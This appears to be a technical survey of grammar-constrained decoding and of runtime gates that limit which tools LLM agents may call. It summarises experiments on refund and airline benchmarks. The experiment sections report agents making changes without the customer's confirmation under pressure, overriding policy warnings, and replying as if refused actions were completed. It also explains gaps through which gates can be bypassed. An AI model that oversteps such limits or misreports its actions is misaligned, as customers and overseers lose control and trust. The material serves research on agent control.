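JSON lists can contain objects that contain further lists, and every bracket has to close in the right order. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot track unlimited nesting. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack. It adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. After `{"refunds": [80, 20`, the top symbol on the stack is for a square bracket, so the decoder allows `]` and masks `}`. If the vocabulary has a token `]}`, that token removes two symbols, and the decoder allows it only if the top two symbols match. Composition also works for pushdown automata, so Koo and colleagues can reuse their method and their proof.

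Many formats need no stack. If a schema lists exactly which fields an object has, it usually also limits the nesting, so a finite automaton is enough. A finite automaton is also enough if the text has a maximum length. No finite automaton can recognize "some number of a's followed by equally many b's" in general, but a matching text of at most 100 characters has at most 50 of each, so an automaton can have a state for every case. A pushdown automaton may still be preferable because it is smaller.

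The stack makes decoding harder in two ways. Some pushdown automata leave a choice between several transitions and, unlike with finite automata, no general procedure can remove these choices. The system by Koo and colleagues reports an error when it finds such a choice, and the grammar's author has to rewrite the grammar. The decoder also cannot compute every mask in advance, because the right mask depends on the stack's current contents.

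*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes a decoder that does most of its work before generation starts. It finds which sequences of grammar symbols the parser will always accept from a given state, and which it will always reject, whatever is on the stack. Only the remaining sequences have to be checked against the stack during generation. According to Park and colleagues, earlier decoders could take over a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. Theirs takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token and prepares grammars almost 18 times as fast as comparable tools.

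They also show that a token can make an output invalid before it completes a symbol. In their toy grammar, a symbol B is an "a" followed by b's, a symbol C is an "a" followed by c's, and the two must alternate, starting with B. The text "aba" contains one complete B and the start of another symbol. Adding the token "b" would make that symbol a second B, but the grammar requires a C. The decoder has to mask "b" at this point because it would detect the error too late if it waited for the symbol to end.

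### Soundness, completeness and the length limit

A decoder is sound if every finished output is in the language $L$. The masking loop is sound because the induction that proves the gate's guarantee also applies to it, and because it allows the end token only in accepting states. In a test by Koo and colleagues, masking raised the share of responses that followed a required output schema from 9% to 100% for Gemma-2B and from 65% to 100% for the larger Gemma-7B.

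A decoder is complete if it excludes no allowed output. The masking loop does not change the scores of allowed tokens, so every allowed output that the model could have produced remains possible. The vocabulary must also contain the tokens needed to spell the output. If a rule requires a hexadecimal number but the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9, the decoder can never produce "ff".

These proofs apply to the algorithm, and software may not implement it correctly. Park and colleagues found published decoders that masked tokens they should have allowed or never finished preprocessing simple grammars.

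Soundness also does not cover unfinished outputs. Applications limit the number of tokens, and in the payment example the model can keep adding digits without breaking the rule. If it reaches the limit after `pay(8000`, the text is the beginning of many allowed calls but is not itself a call. Free-text fields carry the same risk because they allow almost any token for as long as the model continues. This is another case of the liveness problem, since masking prevents invalid endings without ensuring that the model reaches a valid one.

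A developer can make the length limit part of the rule. For each state, the compiler computes the smallest number of tokens needed to reach an accepting state, and the decoder masks any token that would leave too few to get there. Every output then finishes within the limit, but its content may be wrong. If the model is writing 8000 and has room for only one more token after `pay(80`, the decoder forces it to close the bracket, which produces a valid call that pays $80. An incomplete call would have been safer, because the application could have detected and rejected it.

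### How masking distorts probabilities

A masked model behaves differently from the original model with its disallowed outputs thrown away. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to token a and 0.1 to token b. Without the mask, it would produce an allowed ending 1% of the time after a and every time after b.

Both tokens can still lead to an allowed output, so the decoder masks neither, and it picks a 90% of the time. Among the allowed outputs of the unmasked model, however, those that begin with a are rare:

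$$P(a \mid \text{allowed}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 8\%$$

In general, the correct weight for a token is its probability times $h$, the chance that the unmasked model would go on to an allowed ending:

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, \text{allowed}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})\; h(y_{<t}\,v)}{\sum_u p(u \mid y_{<t})\; h(y_{<t}\,u)}$$

Masking replaces $h$ with 1 whenever $h$ is above zero, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a valid output gets the same value as one that is certain to.

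After picking `a`, the model has to write one of the endings it would normally avoid 99% of the time. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in code, where CodeLlama-7B declared a variable as constant and then wrote a loop that had to change it. A decoder that checks types allows the declaration, since many correct programs contain one, but later blocks the change. With the declaration already written, the model usually can't recover. At best it fills the space with legal but useless text, such as comments.

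The distortion also matters when someone reads the output as the model's opinion. If the refund agent would have written "I need the receipt first" 95% of the time but can only answer "approve" or "reject", the mask rescales the remaining 5% to 100%, and the answer looks like a firm decision.

The simplest fix is to generate without a mask and discard outputs until one is allowed, which gives exactly the right distribution. In the example this takes about nine attempts on average (1/0.109 ≈ 9.2), but a model that produces an allowed output once in a million attempts would need a million on average.

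Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park, D'Antoni and other researchers introduced in 2024, keeps the mask and estimates $h$ from earlier runs. It starts by assuming that $h$ is 1 for every beginning that can still lead to a valid output, so its first run is ordinary masking. If that run picks a and the mask then removes 99% of the probability at the next token, the program lowers its estimate of $h$ after a to 0.01, and the next run has only about an 8% chance of picking a. The estimates improve only for beginnings that the program has already tried, so it may need many complete runs to get close to the right distribution. An application that generates only one answer gets little benefit.

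### Decoders that check types and program behavior

A grammar can require a program's brackets to match, but it usually cannot require that every variable be defined or prevent the program from adding a number to a list. Decoders that enforce such rules must still check whether the text so far can become an allowed output, but this is harder to compute. Nagy and colleagues give the example `1 + myString`. Where the program needs a number, this is an error if the expression ends there, but the model could still correct it by continuing with `.length`. The developers of these systems call their rules "semantic" because the rules concern the meaning of code. They don't cover its consequences, so a well-typed program can still delete a customer's records.

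In 2025, Mündler and colleagues built a decoder that allows only well-typed TypeScript code. It tracks the unfinished program and the types of its parts. This works well, but the checker is specific to one property and has to handle details of syntax, such as operator precedence, as well as types.

*ChopChop* is a more general framework in which the user supplies a grammar and a "pruner", a function that removes rule-breaking programs from a set. Nagy and colleagues illustrate it with the task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even.

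1. ChopChop builds a finite description of all the programs that begin this way. There are infinitely many, so the description contains loops.
2. The pruner removes every program that has an even number in it or an odd total.
3. ChopChop checks whether any program is left. One is `1+221`, so the text may stand.

If the next token is "+", the number 2 is final, the pruner removes everything, and ChopChop rejects the token.

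By the soundness theorem, such a decoder returns only valid programs if it can reliably check finished ones, because it returns nothing that fails this final check. This holds even if the check on unfinished text accepts some beginnings that cannot lead to a valid program. The completeness theorem requires that the check on unfinished text never reject a beginning that could still lead to a valid program. Under two common sampling methods, the decoder can then return every valid program that the unconstrained model could, with at least the same probability.

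The theorem's guarantee of "at least the same" probability still allows large distortions. In the example with tokens a and b, masking raises the probability of the allowed outputs that begin with a from 0.9% to 90% and leaves those that begin with b at 10%. No allowed output becomes less likely, but their relative proportions are badly wrong.

For types, no check on unfinished text can be both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues chose completeness, so ChopChop keeps every well-typed program within reach but sometimes follows a beginning that cannot succeed. They tested it on 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. That makes 360 runs per model. The table shows how many produced a program that compiled:

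| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

The grammar alone made results worse because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and excluded many programs that would have compiled. For the same reason, ChopChop did worse than the specialized decoder, which supports more of the language. A sound decoder can still fail to produce a program within the time limit, which was 150 seconds per run. At the highest temperature, only 43 of CodeLlama-13B's 72 runs with ChopChop succeeded. Success meant only that the program compiled, so a function that should find the next perfect square would count even if it always returned 4.

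In a second test, the models had to rewrite short programs without changing what they computed. ChopChop accepted only programs that a list of algebraic rules could prove equivalent to the original. When told to mark off the code clearly, the three models succeeded in 26 of 150 runs without constraints, 39 with a grammar and 124 with ChopChop. The grammar was loose enough to allow English sentences. One output began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which the parser read as a series of function calls. ChopChop rejects this because the words are undefined variables, and no program that uses them can be equivalent to the original.

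ChopChop's checks slow generation considerably. CodeLlama-13B took about 81 milliseconds per token on its own, and the checks added an average of 49 to 173 milliseconds, depending on the task and temperature.

Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, go beyond types to errors that depend on a program's values. Their decoder is for C, and it checks that a program never uses an empty pointer, divides by zero or reads a variable before setting it. Take these two statements in a function that receives a number `num`:

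`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

The request for memory may fail and leave `x` empty, and `num` may be zero. The model cannot repair either problem in later code, so the decoder has to block them unless earlier code has ruled them out. In one generated program, the line `assert(arr)` guaranteed that the pointer `arr` was not empty. When Maghera and colleagues deleted that line, the decoder rejected the bracket that began an access to `arr`.

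AGDECODE translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the missing parts, and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver runs out of time, AGDECODE's conservative mode rejects the token, so every finished program is correct but some correct programs can't be generated. Its speculative mode accepts the token and relies on a later check.

Maghera and colleagues prove that if the solver rejects the beginning of a program, no correct program starts that way. They call this soundness, though Nagy and colleagues would call it completeness. It does not guarantee that all outputs are correct, at least in speculative mode, the mode that Maghera and colleagues tested. In their test, CodeLlama-13B wrote functions for 77 tasks at three temperatures. The prototype accepted a token whenever its check hit the five-second limit, which happened in between 22% and 25%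 of checks. When a later check failed, the prototype could not go back and find the token responsible. Maghera and colleagues report how long the checks took but not how many finished programs were free of the three errors. They conclude that checking every token is mostly too slow, and that checking at the end of each statement is more realistic.

An output can also satisfy every rule without solving the problem. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) shows the difference with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacked blocks. The paper's decoder attaches logical rules to a grammar, such as a rule that the hand cannot pick up a block while it holds another. A plan that picks up and puts down the same block forever obeys every such rule but does not solve the puzzle.

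They therefore add a tree search on top of the mask. The program tries out different continuations, completes each one, scores the result by how close it comes to the goal, and spends more time on the promising branches. The mask makes this affordable because it leaves only 1 to 15 tokens to consider at each step. On 50 puzzles, the two parts contributed very differently for Llama 1B, a very small model:

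| Llama 1B | Plans that obey the rules | Plans that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, no search | 0% | 0% |
| Mask only | 100% | 6% |
| Search only | 40% | 12% |
| Mask and search | 100% | 76% |

On all 600 puzzles, the mask and search together brought Llama 1B to 74% and Llama 70B to 96.8%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.5% without either, which was not significantly different statistically from Llama 70B's result. Much of the improvement comes from knowledge that Albinhassan and colleagues built in. The scores rely on a conventional planning program's estimate of the distance to the goal, and many tasks have no such measure. The rule checks can also become slow, since their running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

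### Models that do not write from left to right

All these decoders are designed for models that write one token after another. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps. In each step, the model predicts a token for every blank position at once, and the program keeps some of the predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next step.

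Masking each position separately does not guarantee valid output when a diffusion language model draws several tokens independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows this with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the masks must allow a point in either position, but the model may then put a point in both and produce "..", which is not a number.

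Their solution makes use of the same independence. Within one step, the probability of a whole text is just the product of the probabilities at each position, so the program can compute the exact chance of an allowed ending. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and let $\beta_i(s)$ be the chance that positions $i+1$ to $n$ take the automaton from state $s$ to an accepting state. The program works backward from the last position $n$, where $\beta_n(s)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others:

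$$\beta_i(s) = \sum_v p_{i+1}(v)\; \beta_{i+1}(\delta(s, v))$$

It then draws the tokens from left to right, giving each token $v$ the weight $p_{i+1}(v)\,\beta_{i+1}(\delta(s,v))$. The factor $\beta$ serves as $h$, which ordinary masking leaves out because it requires too much computation.

Suppose "1" and "." each have probability 0.5 in both positions. The valid texts are "11", "1." and ".1", all equally likely. $\beta$ is 1 after "1", because any second character is valid, and 0.5 after ".", because only "1" is valid. The program therefore starts with "1" two thirds of the time, which is correct, while left-to-right masking would do so only half the time.

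This removes the distortion within a step but not across the whole run, because sampling exactly from a diffusion model's overall distribution over allowed outputs remains intractable. The method also needs a finite automaton, so it cannot handle unlimited nesting, and sampling within a step is exact only if the automaton is deterministic. However, the text's length is fixed from the start, so the output cannot be cut off partway.

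Processing the positions one by one more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon cut the overhead to 4% by repeatedly splitting the text in half and processing the halves in parallel. They tested two open-weight models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. On a benchmark of realistic function calls, Dream's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when it always took the most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random.

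Accuracy improved more when the automaton encoded more of the right answer. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the automaton required correct arithmetic and the right final result, and the accuracy of both models, Dream and LLaDA, rose from about 54% to 100%. For math word problems, the automaton only controlled where formulas could appear. When the models took the most likely tokens, Dream's accuracy on these problems rose from 39.9% to 40.2%, and LLaDA's fell from 49.6% to 49.2%.

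## Offering only the tools that the current state allows

A masking decoder removes the tokens that a grammar does not allow next. An application can do much the same with whole tools, even without access to the model's probabilities, because it sends the model a list of available tools with every request. The application can leave the payment tool off the list until the refund agent has verified the customer.

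### Typestate

The idea comes from programming languages. An ordinary type specifies which operations an object supports, but not when a program may use them, so a compiler that checks only types will accept a program that closes a file and then reads it. In 1986 Strom and Yemini proposed typestate, which adds the object's current state to its type. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), the goal was to catch operations that are syntactically correct but have no defined meaning.

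*Illustrating the Mezzo programming language* (2013) gives the example of a file descriptor, a program's handle on a file. The descriptor starts out uninitialized. The "open" operation works only in that state and makes the descriptor ready, and "close" works only when it is ready, so the descriptor in effect has its own automaton. *Law and Order for Typestate with Borrowing* (2024) describes the typestate of a file handle as a set of traces, which are all the permitted sequences of reads, writes and closes.

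To check these rules, the compiler has to know an object's state at every point in the program. If the program had two references to the same file, one part could close the file while another still treated it as open. Early typestate systems therefore allowed only one reference to each object.

A language model chooses its calls as it runs, so a compiler can't check them in advance as it can a program's, and the application has to enforce the typestate at runtime. Concordat, the Python library by Sikaroudi, does this. The developer writes an agent as a class whose methods are its tools, and annotates each method with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. The library builds the protocol from these annotations.

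### A protocol without dead ends

In Concordat, a protocol is a tuple $P = (S, A, s_0, F, \delta)$ of states, actions, an initial state, final states and transitions. It differs from the automaton for the refund agent in one respect, which is that an action may lead to several states:

$$\delta : S \times A \to 2^S$$

The action `verify_identity`, for example, leads from *start* to the set {*verified*, *denied*}. The model chooses the action, but only the tool's return value determines which of the two states follows.

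The library checks five conditions when the developer defines the class:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every action that a state allows leads to at least one state.
4. Every state is reachable from the initial state.
5. From every state, some path leads to a final state.

The fifth condition rules out dead ends by requiring every state in the protocol to have a path to an outcome. The agent is always in one of these states, so an outcome is still reachable whatever the model and the tools have done so far. Suppose the developer sends rejected refunds to a new state called *rejected* and forgets to make it final or give it any tools. An agent in that state could only keep talking. Concordat will not create a class with such a state, and it reports which state is faulty.

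The condition requires only that a path exist. If a failed identity check led back to *start*, the protocol would still satisfy it, but a customer who has forgotten the password could repeat that loop forever.

Dead ends are a realistic mistake, especially when software writes the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn a shop's written policy into rules for a gate. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. NOMOS fixes this by exempting those tools, but it checks each rule separately, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. Concordat's fifth condition applies to the whole protocol, so it would catch such a pair if both rules were in the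 same protocol.

### What happens on each turn

The program that connects a Concordat agent to a model does the following on every turn:

1. It looks up which actions the current state allows.
2. It sends the model the conversation and only those tools.
3. If the model calls one of them with valid arguments, the program runs the tool and moves to the next state.
4. If the model calls anything else, the program returns an error, and neither the tool nor the state is affected.

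The program also stops the model from making several calls at once, because each call has to start from the state that the previous call left. Early typestate systems allowed only one reference to each object for much the same reason.

The check in the fourth step provides the guarantee, because it stops any attempt to call a tool that is not on the model's list. Withholding a tool makes such attempts rare, but a model can still write the tool's name, perhaps because it used the tool earlier in the conversation.

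Only a human can make some decisions, such as whether to approve a refund. The human has to decide while the program is running, because Concordat cannot yet save a session and resume it after a restart.

Each agent also has a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. The refund agent in Sikaroudi's example may use 50,000 tokens and 10 tool calls. If it hands part of the work to a second agent and gives that agent 20,000 tokens, the library leaves the first agent with 30,000, so the two together can never have more than the original allowance. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so giving the second agent −10,000 tokens would have raised the first agent's allowance to 60,000. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

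### Agents derived from other agents

Programmers often write a new class by extending an existing one. For example, a company might have a carefully reviewed refund agent that other teams extend for their own products. With ordinary inheritance, a team could add a tool that skips the approval step.

Concordat therefore compares the child's protocol $C$ with the parent's protocol $P$ when a team defines the new class. Every final state of the child must also be a final state of the parent. If the actions that the parent lacks are erased from any run of the child, the parent must allow the remaining sequence. Whenever the child enters one of the parent's states, the parent must also be able to be in that state at that point.

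To check every run, the library explores the child's protocol step by step and keeps a set $K$ of the states that the parent could be in. After an action $a$, the new set is

$$K' = \begin{cases} \bigcup_{p \in K} \delta_P(p, a) & \text{if the parent has action } a \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $K'$ is empty, the child has taken one of the parent's actions when the parent forbids it. If the child enters one of the parent's states, that state must be in $K'$, and the library then narrows it to that state alone.

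Sikaroudi gives the example of a `FastRefundAgent`. It extends the original refund agent, where approval completes the refund, by adding a tool called `instant_refund` that leads straight to *refunded*. At the start, $K$ is {*start*}. The parent has no `instant_refund` action, so $K$ stays the same when the child moves to *refunded*. Because *refunded* is not in $K$, the library rejects the class. Its error message gives the route that the parent requires: `verify_identity`, `propose_refund`, `approve_refund`.

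A harmless extension passes. Suppose a team adds a tool `record_complaint` that leads from *start* to a new state where `verify_identity` is the only legal action. The library does not restrict the new state because it has no counterpart in the parent. After the identity check, $K$ is {*verified*, *denied*}, and the child is in one of these two states, as required.

The check compares the names of actions and states and ignores what the tools do. A tool called `goodwill_credit` that pays the customer $80 and leaves the agent in *start* would pass, because the library erases the unknown action and the child is then in a state the parent could also be in. A child that replaces the identity check with code that always returns true would also pass. One exception is that a step reserved for a human in the parent must stay with a human in the child. The child doesn't have to offer every choice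 its parent offers, so it can be much less useful and still pass.

### Customers who refuse to say yes

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a test for customer-service agents that has since become a standard benchmark. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy, six tools that change the database and seven that do not. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot read. These instructions are specific enough that, under the policy, only one final state of the database is correct. The score for a task is

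$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a price.

The benchmark's tools do not enforce the airline's rule that the agent must describe a change and get a "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi compared the benchmark's standard agent with a version that Concordat controlled through a two-state protocol, with the states *chatting* and *confirmed*. Lookup tools were available in both states, but tools that change the database were available only in *confirmed*. A customer message that passed the keyword test for a "yes" set the state to *confirmed*, and any other message set it to *chatting*.

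The benchmark's customers are cooperative, so Sikaroudi told them to act rushed and to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, with words such as "just do it and stop asking". They were to say yes if the agent asked again, so an agent could complete every task by asking twice.

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and gave this reply when asked to confirm. The standard agent, running on gpt-4.1, made a booking the customer had not requested, later changed the original one, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear "yes", described the change again, got the confirmation and made the one correct change.

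The table shows results for the tasks that both agents completed. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, went through the 50 tasks three times, but some runs were lost when Sikaroudi reached a usage limit.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
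| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate drop with Concordat. With Haiku, 13 task-runs succeeded only with the standard agent and 6 only with Concordat. Some of the standard agent's lead came from breaking the rule, because in 11 of those 13 runs it made the change without permission, while the Concordat agent gave up after several refusals and transferred the customer to a human.

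Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the Concordat agent's instructions, saying that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer the customer, and that the agent should restate the change and ask again. With these instructions, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers in the gpt-4.1 runs, compared with 11 for the standard agent. Because the model changed at the same time, the experiment cannot show how much the new sentences helped. The standard agent never received them, and they might have prevented some of its violations without any gate.

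With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, and with Haiku each passed 44 of the 50 tasks. This earlier test also accepted "proceed" and "go ahead" as confirmation. The stricter test would have counted one of the Concordat agent's changes as unconfirmed.

### Full marks for breaking the rule

In the first Haiku run with impatient customers, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full reward to 8 of them. The customers wanted the changes and would have agreed if asked again, so the database ended up in the correct state, and the score does not depend on how it got there. Yao and colleagues had already pointed out this gap, calling a full score "necessary but not sufficient" and mentioning an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation.

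Successful runs can have other faults too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 for forbidden actions, false statements about the policy, invented data and similar faults. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one, depending on the model and the domain. The researchers used GPT-5 to detect the faults. They then checked all 131 flagged cases in the airline domain by hand and agreed with about 94% of them.

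### What the zero means

The gate and the metric used the same test for "yes", so the experiment's real findings are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little task success changed when the gate prevented this. To check the violation rate, Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 of them, the customer pushed back or confirmed nothing, for example by giving a user ID. In the other two, both from the same task, the customer had said "go ahead".

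The simulated customers also made the test for "yes" seem more reliable than it is. Their instructions told them to begin a real confirmation with "yes" and never to use the word when pushing back. A real customer might write "Yes, I'm still here, hurry up", which would unlock every tool that changes the database. Any gate that relies on labels has this problem of deciding what counts as consent. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

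A single "yes" also unlocks too much. The tools stay available until the customer's next message, so the agent can make several changes, or a different change from the one it described. In Yu and colleagues' system, each confirmation allows only one attempt at a change. They found that under this rule, a model without a gate broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of its calls that changed the database, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by tying each confirmation to a particular action, its arguments and the details shown to the user, so that a "yes" to one change cannot authorize another.

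The study covers one domain and two models, with a pressure scenario that Sikaroudi designed. A rate limit forced about two thirds of the gpt-4.1 tasks to be rerun. Real customers may also press an agent in ways that simulated ones do not. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the benchmark's simulated customers with humans, kept the agent and scoring the same, and reports that the two groups behaved differently.

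### When a tool disappears

In the first live run of Concordat, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the model's list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the instructions explaining that the available tools can change and that earlier results stay valid. Each tool result now also ends with a list of the actions allowed next.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports the same confusion in Manus, a general-purpose agent. When the conversation refers to tools that are no longer defined, models tend to produce malformed calls or invent actions. Ji also objects that changing the list of tools makes requests more expensive. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed, in one case $0.30 instead of $3 per million tokens, but only if the new request begins exactly like the old one. Tool definitions usually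 come near the beginning, so changing them loses the discount for everything that follows.

Manus therefore leaves all the tool definitions in place and uses a state machine to mask the name tokens of tools that are not currently allowed. Its tool names share prefixes such as "browser_", so the program can restrict the model to one group of tools by writing the prefix for it. This requires a provider that lets the application begin the model's answer or control which tokens it can choose.

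Ji does not measure the confusion. A changing tool list is also not always more expensive. With Haiku, the Concordat agent cost slightly less than the standard agent ($1.64 against $1.76 in the first run under pressure), which Sikaroudi attributes to sending fewer tool definitions. With gpt-4.1, it cost more ($3.47 against $3.13) because the conversations were longer. A typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls, so a changing list could add more to its cost.

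A shorter list of tools can also help the model choose. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) records what information each tool needs and what it produces, and shows the agent only the tools that help it towards its goal from the current state. This is meant to avoid distracting the agent with irrelevant or premature tools.

### When a call is refused

The alternative is to show the model every tool and refuse the calls that break a rule. Zhang, Kweon and Han (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They had a language model turn the airline's policy into 16 rules and compared four ways of using them. The agent, Qwen3-235B, had the written policy with all four and attempted the 50 tasks twice.

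| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39% | 26 |
| Tool results showed which changes the rules forbade | 52% | 4 |
| A forbidden call failed once with a warning, but went through if repeated | 49% | 8 |
| Forbidden calls always failed | 54% | 0 |

The differences in task success between the last three are within the margin of error. A warning was weaker than a refusal at preventing forbidden changes because the agent often repeated the call when the simulated customer pressed it. In one case it acknowledged the warning but accepted the customer's claim that a colleague had promised the cancellation, and went ahead "as a goodwill gesture".

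Refusing forbidden actions helps little if a model seldom tries them. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B passed 73.0% of tasks without the gate and 75.5% with it, which is not a significant difference. In most of its errors, it made a change that the policy allowed but got a detail wrong, such as the flight.

Models often respond to a refusal by trying again. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gate refused calls in 29 turns, and the agent retried in 22 of them. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes an airline task in which the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A useful error message can help the agent find an alternative to retrying. When the gate blocked a cancellation and gave the reason, Zhang and colleagues' agent told the customer which conditions would have made the reservation eligible.

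The agent also has to receive the refusal message in the same turn. In a version of the test where it learned of a refusal only on the next turn, 70 of 86 refused actions read as completed work in its replies. The gate had stopped those actions, but the user would have believed that they had happened. When the notice came in the same turn, none of the 89 refused actions read as completed.

Neither Sikaroudi nor Zhang and colleagues compared withholding with refusal on the same model and tasks, so it is unclear which leads to better work. Withholding a tool prevents a failed call, but it only works for rules that the application can decide before it knows the call's arguments. Of the calls that Zhang and colleagues' gate refused, 14 would have cancelled an ineligible reservation and 8 would have paid the wrong compensation. To prevent these calls by withholding, the application would have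 had to remove the cancellation and compensation tools altogether, even for customers entitled to a cancellation or compensation.

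## Rules that depend on data and history

A gate that decides whether an agent may cancel a reservation needs the reservation number in the call and the results of earlier checks on that reservation. The automata described so far don't keep these details, because they read labels from a fixed list and their only memory is the current state.

### Where finite states run out

Suppose a customer has $n$ open orders, and the agent may cancel an order only after the customer has confirmed that particular cancellation. The customer may have confirmed any subset of the orders. Any two different subsets differ in at least one order, say order 7, so the agent may cancel order 7 after one history but not after the other. If both histories led to the same state, the automaton would either allow both cancellations or forbid both, and it would be wrong about one of them. It therefore needs a separate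 state for every subset, which makes $2^n$ states, or 1,024 for ten orders and more than a billion for thirty.

A developer who knows the order numbers in advance can avoid this by running $n$ two-state automata side by side, one for each order. But new orders arrive after the developer has written the protocol, so the gate needs one rule that applies to every order number.

The rule "refund only to the original payment method" is even harder to enforce. After a purchase with card $x$, the agent may refund only to $x$, so by the same argument every possible card needs its own state. The number of possible cards has no upper limit, so no finite automaton can enforce the rule.

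Developers can keep the automaton and use other code to store and compare the values. Alternatively, the gate can store the whole trace and check it against a logical formula.

### Formulas about whole traces

In the refund example, a supervisor approved $80 and the model then called `pay(8000)`, which the automaton allowed because every payment had the same label. The missing rule is that every payment must follow an approval for the same order and the same amount. In the notation that He and colleagues use for Soteria, it looks like this:

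$$\forall p{:}\,\text{pay}\ \ \exists a{:}\,\text{approve}.\quad a \prec p\ \wedge\ a.\text{order} = p.\text{order}\ \wedge\ a.\text{amount} = p.\text{amount}$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", and $a \prec p$ means that $a$ happened before $p$. Such a formula is first-order because its variables stand for individual things, here calls and the values in them, and temporal because it refers to the order of events. To check a proposed payment, a gate can search the trace for a matching approval.

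Small gaps in such formulas matter. Two payments of $80 after a single approval satisfy this one, because the same approval can serve for both. To exclude the second payment, the developer has to add another rule:

$$\forall p, p'{:}\,\text{pay}.\quad p.\text{order} = p'.\text{order} \Rightarrow p = p'$$

A rule that checks the trace for evidence also accepts outdated evidence. Soteria's rules for a shop allow the agent to cancel an order if an earlier lookup returned the status "pending". If the warehouse ships the order between the lookup and the cancellation, the old result is still in the trace, so the rule still allows the cancellation.

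### Agent-C: a solver checks each call

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, reduces this problem by letting rules refer to the tools' current data. Tool developers supply small read-only functions, such as one that compares the payment method proposed for a refund with the method on record for the order.

Developers write the rules in a small language whose main predicates are Before and After. Before takes a call $P$ with a condition $\phi_1$, and an earlier call $P'$ with a condition $\phi_2$. Its translation into first-order logic is, in slightly simplified notation:

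$$\forall t.\ (\text{call}_t = P \wedge \phi_1)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists t' < t.\ (\text{call}_{t'} = P' \wedge \phi_2)$$

For After, $t'$ must be later than $t$. One of the shop's rules uses Before to protect order details. The agent can look up an order only if it has already searched for the customer by email, the search succeeded, and the customer found owns the order.

Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

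1. The model writes a tool's name and arguments. With an open-weight model, Agent-C restricts the tokens to a grammar for tool calls, and it discards a single argument if the type is wrong.
2. Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need for this call.
3. It translates the trace, extended by the proposed call, into logical facts and passes them, together with the rules, to an automatic solver called Z3.
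4. The solver determines whether any complete trace begins with these events and satisfies all the rules. If so, the tool runs.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
6. After a set number of failures, Agent-C inserts a call to `emit_error`. This tool changes nothing except the prompt, where it leaves an error message for the model's next attempt.

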